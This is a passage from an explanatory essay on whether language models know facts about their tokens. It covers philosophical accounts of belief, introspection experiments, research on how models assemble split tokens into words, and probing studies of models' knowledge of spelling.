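Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping centre. The objection is a reason to add the range test to Harding's conditions. A vector that affects only the next word might be part of a narrow mechanism for continuing French text. If the same vector also affects translation and answers to questions, it more plausibly represents the token's language.

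### What knowledge adds

Philosophers generally agree that knowing something requires a true, well-supported belief. A model could therefore represent that a token is French without knowing it, if the representation isn't a belief.

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich gave the name "subdoxastic states" to internal states that contribute to beliefs without being beliefs themselves. For example, people's minds may store rules of grammar and apply them to every sentence they hear, although most speakers can't state the rules. Stich pointed out that people can't consciously access such states, and that the states are largely isolated from inference. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, Noam Chomsky is mistaken about grammar. Even if your language system stores that rule, you won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with your beliefs.

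It is unclear how to apply the test of consciousness to a language model, but researchers can study whether a state is isolated from inference. Suppose someone tells the invented model that every French word in a list should go in the left-hand column. If the state that makes it continue "du pain" in French also lets it put *pain* on the left, that state combines with new information as a belief would.

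In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language of a hundred sentences made from ten names and ten predicates. One speaker might learn the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learns the twenty words. Both would understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker forgot a name, they would no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing it. Evans held that tacit knowledge of the words consists in this kind of causal structure. A similar test would distinguish the invented model from the table of token counts. Deleting one row of the table affects one phrase, but disabling a state that represents French should affect many French words together.

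Evans thought that belief requires more than tacit knowledge. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food shows this only by not eating it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also keep it away from a child or give it to an enemy. Evans also held that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for other properties and things they can think about. On this view, a model that could believe that *pain* is French should also be able to believe that *pain* is a noun and that *chien* is French.

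*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise requires more of beliefs than of linguistic representations. In addition to accuracy and use, it requires coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart in Harding's conditions.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be true, and not only for its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And a system that represents an outcome might believe it has occurred or have it as a goal.

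A feature that is active on French text might represent that the current token is French, that the next token should be French, or that the user has asked about France. Only the first would represent a fact about the current token. Researchers can't tell which it is by turning the feature up and getting French output, because they would expect the same result if the feature represented a goal of writing French.

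Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. A model's weights might store the fact that *chien* is French while the model is reading a recipe in English. To avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds, he proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat could have, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. A model can much more easily have something like a belief about a token in this sense, though calling it knowledge would mislead anyone thinking of human knowledge.

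### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows that *pain* is French is to ask it, but its answer may not come from the information it uses when it writes French.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this for grammar and word prediction in 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the grammar experiment they used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

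preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should agree with those probabilities more closely than with another model's.

That comparison isn't fair if the other model is very different, since models with similar training tend to agree anyway. Song and colleagues therefore included very similar models, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. After accounting for similarity, they found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities especially well. Even within one model, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar experiment.

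The models' answers about grammar were nonetheless more accurate than chance, so the models had not simply misunderstood the questions. In a second experiment, the models had to choose between two possible next words in Wikipedia articles, news stories, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Again, a model's answers showed no special match with its own probabilities.

Given this result, we shouldn't treat a correct report as evidence about the state that guides a model's writing. But the result doesn't show that models lack knowledge of language. A model can know that *pain* is French without knowing what probability it gives to *pain*, just as a person can know a word without knowing how often they use it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result. They also didn't train the models they tested to introspect, whereas Binder and colleagues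 had reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did. Song and colleagues reply that this earlier work didn't adequately control for similarity between models.

### Prediction and truth

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, warned in 2022 against using words like "knows" too readily of language models. He distinguished knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He argued that a bare language model does only the first, however much its output looks like the second.

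The warning is a reasonable caution against inferring knowledge from fluent output. But Yetman points out that saying a model predicts words doesn't explain how it predicts them, and it might do so by representing the world. Shanahan's contrast is also less sharp for facts about tokens, since the likelihood of "Burundi" coming next is itself a fact about text.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if models did represent the world. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. They argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text are more like the imagining in this respect. Those states serve to help the model assign the right probabilities to the next token. If a simple but false picture of the world did this better than a true one, its falsehood would not be a defect. On this argument,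 none of the model's states are beliefs, so none can be knowledge.

The argument has several possible exceptions. Developers usually train chatbots further on human ratings, which may reward truthfulness and so give the model's internal states the function of being true. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text that people selected for its truth might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that these links to truth are imperfect, since human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

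The argument depends on a gap between the training data and the world. If most of the text said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a state that represented this falsehood would help the model predict the text. The gap is much smaller when the fact is about the language of the text. A French sentence in the training data is part of the French usage that makes its words French, so a state that wrongly represented the sentence as English would usually make prediction worse.

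In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts chosen by its makers, rather than the world directly. The makers remove text they consider poor and text whose language their software can't identify. If Ruyant is right, facts about which texts are French are more clearly part of what the model represents than facts about Australia are. But the account concerns what the whole model represents to its users, so it doesn't establish that any internal state should be judged by whether it is true.

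A representation of a fact about language can also be useful without being true. Written Danish and Norwegian are very similar, so a model trained on plenty of Danish and little Norwegian might predict both well while representing all of it as Danish. That representation would be false of the Norwegian text but might barely worsen the model's predictions. Hofweber and colleagues could still say that the representation's function was prediction and that its falsehood was no defect.

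Their argument is stronger for spelling. A model isn't given the letters in *cro*, so it has to learn them from text where people spell words out or count letters, and these people make mistakes. If a popular joke gave the wrong number of letters in a word, a state that encoded the wrong number would help the model predict the joke.

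## How a model combines tokens into words

The tokenizer of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of these pieces means north or east, and *he* and *astern* are English words with unrelated meanings. If the internal-unit claim is true, the model computes with one state for each piece and has none for the whole word. If the claim is false, researchers should be able to find a vector inside the model that represents *northeastern* as a whole.

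In a transformer, attention cannot read from later positions, so the model has all four pieces of the word only from *astern* onwards, though it may guess the word sooner. The embedding of *astern* is the same in every text, so the model must combine the pieces in one of the layers after the embedding.

Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to describe how the first layers of a model they had trained mapped split and compound words to a "semantic representation".

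### Token information fades at the end of a word

If the vector at the end of a word stored a list of the word's tokens, a probe should be able to read them off. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to do this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At each layer, they trained separate probes to identify the current token, the next token and the tokens one, two and three places back. They then tested the probes on names such as *Star Wars* and on words that the tokenizer splits.

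At the last token of a name or split word, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens, including earlier parts of the same name such as *Star*, showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call the drop token erasure and interpret it as the trace of a process that replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

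They also used the effect to score sequences of tokens. The score is higher if the probability that the probes give to the sequence's own tokens falls between layers 1 and 9, and lower if the probability falls for tokens just outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were split words or names. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% were, though some of the others were plausible units, such as "thank you for your understanding". The score found fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. Erasure is therefore a clear difference on average, but a poor way to tell whether a model treats a particular sequence as a unit.

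The model almost certainly keeps the information, so the word "erasure" is also misleading. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last position. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical vectors. They also recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, though they used the vectors at every position in a layer, not just the last.

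The vector at *astern* must therefore still depend on exactly which tokens came before it. The probes show only that a linear classifier can no longer easily read those tokens from the vector. Those tokens may also be hard for later layers to use, because attention reads vectors by multiplying them by matrices. But the probes were trained mainly on ordinary tokens, so they might miss information that the model stores in a different form at the ends of words.

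### Reading the whole word from one vector

The pieces could become harder to read without a word taking their place. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the word itself, mainly in Llama-2-7b. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 English words, each two to four tokens long, while keeping typical endings such as *ing* at the end. A simple classifier using the last token's vector in layer 13 distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy, compared with only 61% using the second-last token's vector. The gap makes it unlikely that the classifier was just detecting tokens that often occur together.

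To find out which word a vector represents, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into pieces, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. They then used a variant of the logit lens to compare the vector at *ts* with every row of the embedding matrix. At layer 15, the nearest row was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. The model also recovered about 40% of words that contained a typo.

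This comparison can't work for *northeastern*, which has no row of its own. For words that the tokenizer always splits, Kaplan and colleagues took the last token's vector and substituted it for the X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words are missing from the model's inner lexicon, their name for the words it can assemble into single representations. The method may also have missed some words that the model did assemble.

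A model could pass this test without any word-level representation by storing a list of the pieces in the last vector and reading them out. The erasure results make that less likely, since the probes had trouble finding such a list. Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the model uses the assembled word for more than repetition. They gave it the prompt "The capital of [country] is" with the country's name split in two, and it answered correctly 88% of the time. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%.

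They then gave the assembled vectors their own vocabulary entries, so that words that had taken several tokens now took one. They trained only an adjustment to the new entries and left the rest of Llama-2-7b unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before. A single vector could therefore replace a word's separate tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

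### Splitting words on purpose

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated what attention and the MLPs each contribute to this process. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer treats as single tokens and split them artificially. The model can thus receive *poor* either intact or as po·or, and the vector for the intact word provides a standard for judging the split one. Busigin and Pinter call the similarity between the two canonicity:

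canonicity = cos(vector at the last piece of the split word, vector of the intact word)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter take both vectors from layer 30, the second-last of the model's 32 layers, which they number from zero. To check whether canonicity is related to the model's behaviour, they compared its predictions for what comes after the split word and after the intact word. The top predictions matched 78% of the time for the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the 20% with the lowest.

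The split po·or has a canonicity of 0.91, while err·or has only 0.48. Both end in *or*, so the vector at the last position starts from the same embedding in each. The difference must come from *po* and *err*, and only attention can carry it across. Busigin and Pinter tested this by activation patching on 6,409 such pairs. They copied the output of attention at *or* from the run on po·or into the run on err·or and measured how far the vector in layer 30 had moved towards the vector for intact *poor*:

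share of gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

All three terms are similarities to the intact word from the successful split, here *poor*. They averaged 0.44 for failed splits such as err·or, 0.91 for successful ones such as po·or, and 0.69 for failed splits after patching one attention output in layer 1, the model's second layer. The patch therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap between failed and successful splits. Patches before layer 1 had no effect, and patches to attention in later layers had little.

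Other pairs share their first token, such as fo·lder (canonicity 0.94) and fo·od (0.51). Attention brings almost the same information from *fo* in both cases, so patching its output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization has two stages, in which attention brings a signal about the earlier token to the last position and the MLP then combines it with the last token.

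The signal from attention is small. Each layer's attention has several heads, which weight the earlier positions independently. Three heads in layer 1 together closed 39% of the gap, but the vectors they wrote pointed only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine of about 0.05. Attention therefore gives the last position information specific to *po* that the MLP can use to build *poor*, rather than the finished word.

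Busigin and Pinter tested whether early attention matters this much even when there is no word to assemble by trying the same patch on pairs of two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. For split words, the attention patch also made the model's top prediction match the one for the intact word, such as *poor*, in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5% before patching. Inserting a vector from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

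One weakness of canonicity is that it compares vectors close to the model's output, where two inputs that lead to the same prediction might have similar vectors even if the model never assembled a word. This is less of a problem for Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with embeddings, because it identifies the word itself in the middle layers. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might process a split word well with a vector that points in a different direction, which canonicity would wrongly count as a failure.

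The two groups also disagree about what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve stored words, roughly as one looks up a dictionary entry. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer-1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of a sudden step rules out a lookup. But if the MLP had looked up a stored vector, adding more or less of that vector would also change the result gradually, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

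### Splits that fail

Busigin and Pinter split *advanced* in two ways. After ad·vanced, the model predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". After advance·d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would turn the *d* into *draft* or *diet*, apparently because it treated the *d* as the start of a new word. Other words show a similar contrast.

| Word | Split | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
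|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh·own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| shown | show·n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | med·ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| median | media·n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |
| cried | c·ried | 0.92 | out, a comma, the |
| cried | cr·ied | 0.29 | ie, it, e |

The splits that fail, *advance·d* and *show·n*, are the ones a linguist would prefer, because they separate a verb from its ending. One possible reason is that the tokenizer always gives the model *advanced* as a single token, so during training the model would seldom if ever have received *advance* and then *d* as a spelling of that word. Detokenization evidently requires more than the right letters in the right order. The failures don't measure how often the model misreads ordinary text, since the tokenizer doesn't produce these splits.

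The model's early layers contain signs of whether a split will succeed. A linear probe on vectors from layer 2 ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time, and 97% of the time when the words appeared in sentences. Busigin and Pinter used only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so these figures don't cover intermediate cases.

### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six tokens. In part·ic·ipa·tion and ant·ic·ipa·tion, for example, only the first token differs, and information about it must travel three positions to reach the last. To measure how soon it arrives, they patched the entire residual stream vector at the last position, one layer at a time. This closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The middle positions help pass the information along. When they replaced the vectors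 at all the middle positions with those from a failed split, canonicity at the last position dropped by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested, which span eight families and 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed depended on how a model encodes word order. Six of the models use rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between two tokens. For two-token words, these models reached the 80% mark by layer 3. Five models with older designs learn a separate vector for each absolute position in the text, and they reached it between layers 5 and 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head can find the preceding token more easily when it has access to distances, but they haven't tested this explanation.

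The twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the words were English. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, used a different method on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave these models text one character at a time and searched the internal vectors for the tokens the tokenizer would normally have produced. They recovered about 96% of these tokens in Gemma but only about half in Qwen. When they removed the direction corresponding to each such token, starting in the early layers, the models answered multiple-choice questions less accurately. Starting the removal in later layers had little effect. This is further evidence that models assemble larger units early and then use them. It doesn't show whether those units are words or tokens, because the researchers searched only for entries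 in the vocabulary.

The best evidence for newer models and other languages comes from Mehta, Subramani and colleagues' *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). They studied fourteen languages, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, using a repetition prompt like that of Kaplan and colleagues. They found that models often assemble a word in steps. For example, the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into L·ay·la. *Lay* was readable at the second token in the first layer, and *Layla* was readable at the last token in the fifth. They observed such partial words in several languages, including Gujarati.

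Detokenization is a much bigger task in some languages than in English. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, as for the same text in English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that layers 0 to 3 have to reconstruct the boundaries of fragmented Arabic words before the model can process meaning. Neither study repeats Busigin and Pinter's paired patching, so it is unclear whether attention and the MLPs divide the work the same way in these languages.

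### Copying by word and by token

After a model has combined tokens into a word, it may still need the individual tokens, for instance to copy an unfamiliar string exactly. Induction heads, known since 2021, are attention heads that copy text from earlier in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into w·ax·wing, and then *w* appears again. An induction head attends to the earlier *ax* and makes *ax* more likely to come next.

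Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of the earlier word, here *wing*, where the model should have assembled the word's representation. The researchers identified these heads by patching each head's output at the position just before a repeated word or name and measuring the probability of the second token of that word or name. A head that makes *ax* more likely before *w* has appeared is probably carrying more than one token.

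They then disabled each kind by replacing its heads' outputs with average values. Without its strongest token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and find synonyms. Without its strongest concept induction heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy random tokens. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either kind of head is enough for that. When Llama-3-8b was supposed to copy a short Python loop with 32 token induction heads disabled, it rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way of writing the same thing.

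The name "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading. One patient with a brain injury read the word CANARY aloud as "parrot". He could apparently access the word's meaning but not its letters. The separation between the routes was clear in three of the four models Feucht and colleagues tested, but less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Another study from the same laboratory, the Bau Lab, used these heads to separate different kinds of information within a single vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give the example of *boat*. A model may need to represent that a boat floats on water, but also that the word begins with *b* and rhymes with *coat*. Each attention head has one matrix, V, for extracting information from a vector and another, O, for writing the result to the residual stream. Adding up the products of these matrices for the 80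 strongest concept induction heads gives a transformation called the concept lens:

concept lens = sum of O × V over the 80 heads

Applying the concept lens to a vector should bring out the information about meaning. To test this, Feucht, Wallace and Bau took vectors for capitals and countries from Llama-2-7b and checked sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should be closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. The sums gave the right answer 47% of the time with the original vectors and 80% of the time with the lens applied.

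The corresponding token lens, built from token induction heads, worked better for changes in a word's written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy for this kind of sum, compared with about 30% for the original vectors. So the vector at one position can contain information about both a word's meaning and its form, and different heads extract different parts of it. Feucht and colleagues call these parts subspaces, meaning limited sets of directions within the vector. Both lenses use all 4,096 dimensions, but keeping only the 256 strongest directions didn't reduce accuracy.

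### Whether the units are tokens

The internal-unit claim does not hold in general for the models tested. They produce nearly the same vector for *shown* and sh·own, although the tokens differ, and very different vectors for po·or and err·or, although both end in the same token. The vector at the end of a split word therefore depends more on the word than on the token at that position. The erasure results for *Star Wars* suggest that some units are larger than words.

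The assembled vector still sits at the position of *astern*, and assembling the word neither removes the other three vectors nor saves any computation. A defender of the claim could point to these facts, but they don't limit what the vector represents. In most of the cases that Kaplan and colleagues tested, a vector at the last token was enough for the model to reproduce the entire word.

The claim that language models think or know in tokens is more accurate for some parts of a model. Each vocabulary entry has its own embedding by design. Earlier positions in a split word don't show the erasure found at the last one, and token induction heads copy text one token at a time. Many common English words are single tokens, and for these words a state that represents the token is hard to distinguish from one that represents the word.

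The most detailed causal evidence comes from words that the tokenizer would never split in practice. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words like *northeastern* because they have no single-token version for comparison. The repetition experiments include such words, but they show only that the model can recover the word from one vector, not how it built that vector. It is still unknown, even in Llama 2, whether the model builds *northeastern* through the same two stages as *poor*.

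## What a model knows about the spelling of its tokens

Chatbots were long notorious for miscounting the r's in *strawberry*. As with the s's in *croissant*, the letters are not in the input. If the tokenizer splits the word into *straw* and *berry*, combining the two pieces into one vector for the whole word doesn't supply the letters either.

To count the letters in a word, a model must have learned in training which letters its tokens contain, retrieve those letters when a question calls for them, and count them correctly. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks information about spelling.

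### How training can teach spelling

The most obvious source of a model's spelling knowledge is text that spells words out, as in "t h e". If this were the main source, we would expect models to know the letters of common tokens best, because people have more occasions to spell them out. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) tested this with probes that predicted from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter, such as the *a* in *cat*. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the letters of common tokens were no easier to recover than those of rare ones.

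Kaushal and Mahowald propose two less direct sources, one of which is variation in tokenization. GPT tokenizers treat *dictionary* as one token after a space, but without the space they split it into *d* and *ictionary*. The plural after a space becomes *diction* and *aries*, and the misspelling *dicionary* becomes *d*, *icion* and *ary*. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but learning how the tokens are spelled would cover all of them and any new split. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like *dictionary*, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 different tokenizations in a sample of one large training corpus.

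To test the idea, they trained simple word vectors, an older method that learns one fixed vector per token from its neighbours. They scored the probe by F1, which balances missed letters against false alarms; guessing gets about 50. Splitting 5% of the words into tokens at random raised F1 from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them that way lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small, and nobody has shown that it is the same size in a full language model.

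The other source is grammar. About 12% of English words contain a *y*, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that can identify an adverb can guess that it contains a *y*. A probe given only grammatical information about each token had an F1 of up to 61.2, so grammar helps predict spelling, but much less than GPT-J's embeddings do.

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) found that the tokenizer itself also reveals information about letters. They trained a 12-layer model, nanoGPT, on web text, then used probes to predict whether a token contained a given letter. The probes were right 66.7% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Next, they trained the model on text in which a different random string replaced each vocabulary entry, so that *she*, for example, might always appear as *wij*. This kept the grammar but broke the connection between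 a word's letters and its meaning. Accuracy fell to 53.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

In another version, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which left no words or grammar. The probes still reached 58.2% accuracy. With whole words as tokens, accuracy on the same text dropped to exactly 50%.

The toy tokenizer that learned from *hug* and *pug* shows how this can happen. It never outputs the token *u* followed by the token *g*, because its first rule merges them. In a large vocabulary with the same rule, tokens that begin with *g* would rarely follow tokens that end in *u*. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore also learns something about their first and last letters. Sato and Sasano confirmed the effect with a tokenizer whose rules they wrote themselves. Accuracy on random letters was 62.4%. It fell to 50.1% when they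 replaced every token in the text with a random one of the same length, which removed the traces of the rules.

### How well current models handle letters

How well the models of 2026 handle letters depends on the task. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on CUTE, a benchmark of tasks that involve the letters and words of English text. When it answered without writing out any reasoning, the model spelled every test word correctly and was right 84% of the time about whether a word contained a given letter, but it inserted a letter correctly only 21% of the time. Its average over all 14 tasks rose from 75% to 89% when it could write out its reasoning first. The model evidently has the spellings, since it can write them out, but it often fails to use them when it has to answer directly.

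*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. After four worked examples, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters correctly counted the characters in a string 70%, 88% and 96% of the time. Several of the larger models were nearly perfect at deciding whether a string contained a certain letter. However, when asked to extract the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, the best model succeeded in only 6.75% of cases.

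Larni and colleagues attribute many of the errors to tokenization. Models that answered without reasoning gave the right length 97.7% of the time for single-token English words, but only 46.2% of the time for words of six or more tokens. That comparison is weak on its own, because words with more tokens are usually longer. Their tests with random strings are better evidence. The strings were as long as the English words, but tokenizers split them into pieces averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Where the models' accuracy differed significantly between the two, random strings were easier in 23 of 25 cases, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity caused the errors.

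Small models are much worse at counting a particular letter. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, all released in 2024, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer, typically 1, to most questions, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

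For the closed models behind popular chatbots, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini get variations of the strawberry question wrong, such as counting the r's in a made-up word or in *strawberry* misspelled with an extra *r*. The researchers picked these examples by hand and give no error rate, and newer models may do better. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is little evidence of what a model knows about the spelling of other words.

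### Looking for letters in the embeddings

A token's spelling is the same in every text, so the token's embedding is a natural place for a model to store it. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly for GPT2-Medium and 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large. It spelled none when they replaced the embeddings with random vectors.

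Some of this success came from related words in the training set, since a probe that has learned to spell *dog* can make a good guess at *dogs*. When Itzhak and Levy removed these words, the scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%.

Kaushal and Mahowald report far better results for probes that only had to detect whether a letter was present, with an F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J against 48.4 for random vectors. But 93.7 is hard to reconcile with their scores for individual letters, which are between 83 and 86 for *a*, *e*, *o* and *u*. Sato and Sasano conclude from the original charts that it is the score for the letter *z* alone. They measured an accuracy of 88.0% for GPT-J across the whole alphabet, which dropped to 84.0% when they matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can otherwise beat chance just by estimating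 length.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that embeddings do not fully encode a token's characters. Their probes predicted the letter at a particular position, from the first to the fifth. For Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy declined with each later position. For a fourth model, Amber-6.7B, even the first letter was hard to recover. All the models could spell much better when asked. After three examples like "hello : h e l l o", Llama3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without a mistake.

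The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Whether *cat* contains an *a* is a yes-or-no question, and information about grammar helps to answer it. Naming the third letter is harder because there are 26 possible answers and the order matters. Spelling the whole token is harder still because every letter must be right. A probe that got each letter of a five-letter token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would correctly spell only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of such tokens. The studies used different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but all of them are consistent with embeddings that contain a good deal of information about spelling and omit much of it.

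Embeddings have enough room for the rest of a token's spelling. Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings specifically for spelling, and a new probe could then spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them. But a RoBERTa-Large model that started training with these embeddings soon predicted text no better than one that started with random embeddings. This suggests that complete spellings in its embeddings do little to help a model predict text.

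Hiraoka and Inui looked for the missing information in later layers. They gave the model a prompt that stopped partway through a spelling, such as "token: t o", and trained probes to predict the next letter, *k*, from the vector at the last position. In most of the models, accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer, becoming almost perfect towards the final layers. The breakthrough layer was a little under halfway through Llama3-8B and later in Gemma-7B.

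In the last layers, a probe should be able to read any letter the model will get right, because the model is about to output that letter, here *k*, from the same vector. The breakthrough therefore marks where the letter becomes available for output, and the model may have retrieved it earlier. Hiraoka and Inui also estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the correct letter. These were mostly in the middle layers for the first letter and mostly near the end for later letters. Disabling the neurons would be a stronger test. Even so, the model spells 94% of its tokens although their embeddings contain incomplete spellings, so it must store the rest of the spelling information in the weights of its layers.

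### Changing the tokens but not the text

A model that depended on receiving exactly the tokens it was trained on should fail when *hugs* arrives as h·u·g·s. *Broken Tokens?* tested this with three chatbot models on 20 benchmarks, including school science, general knowledge and mathematics. Each model got the same questions in the canonical tokenization, in a random finer one, and as single characters. None had been trained to handle the last two. The table shows how much of its canonical performance each model kept.

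| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that were initially more accurate also kept more of their performance. All three did better when they could write a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. One likely reason is that they write their answers in canonical tokens, which then become part of the text they are continuing. The results fit the evidence that early layers rebuild words from unusual pieces. They also count against the idea that a model can access its knowledge only through particular tokens, since most of the facts remained available when a word like *hugs* was split into four tokens.

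Models did better on some tasks with the unusual tokens. Llama-3.1-8B counted the most common letter in a word correctly 73.5% of the time with single characters and 66.5% with canonical tokens. Its score for describing what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. But on CUTE, which also tests spelling, single characters lowered the accuracy of all three models, by 15 points in Llama's case. Direct access to letters can help, but reading text in a form the model never trained on also hurts its performance, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

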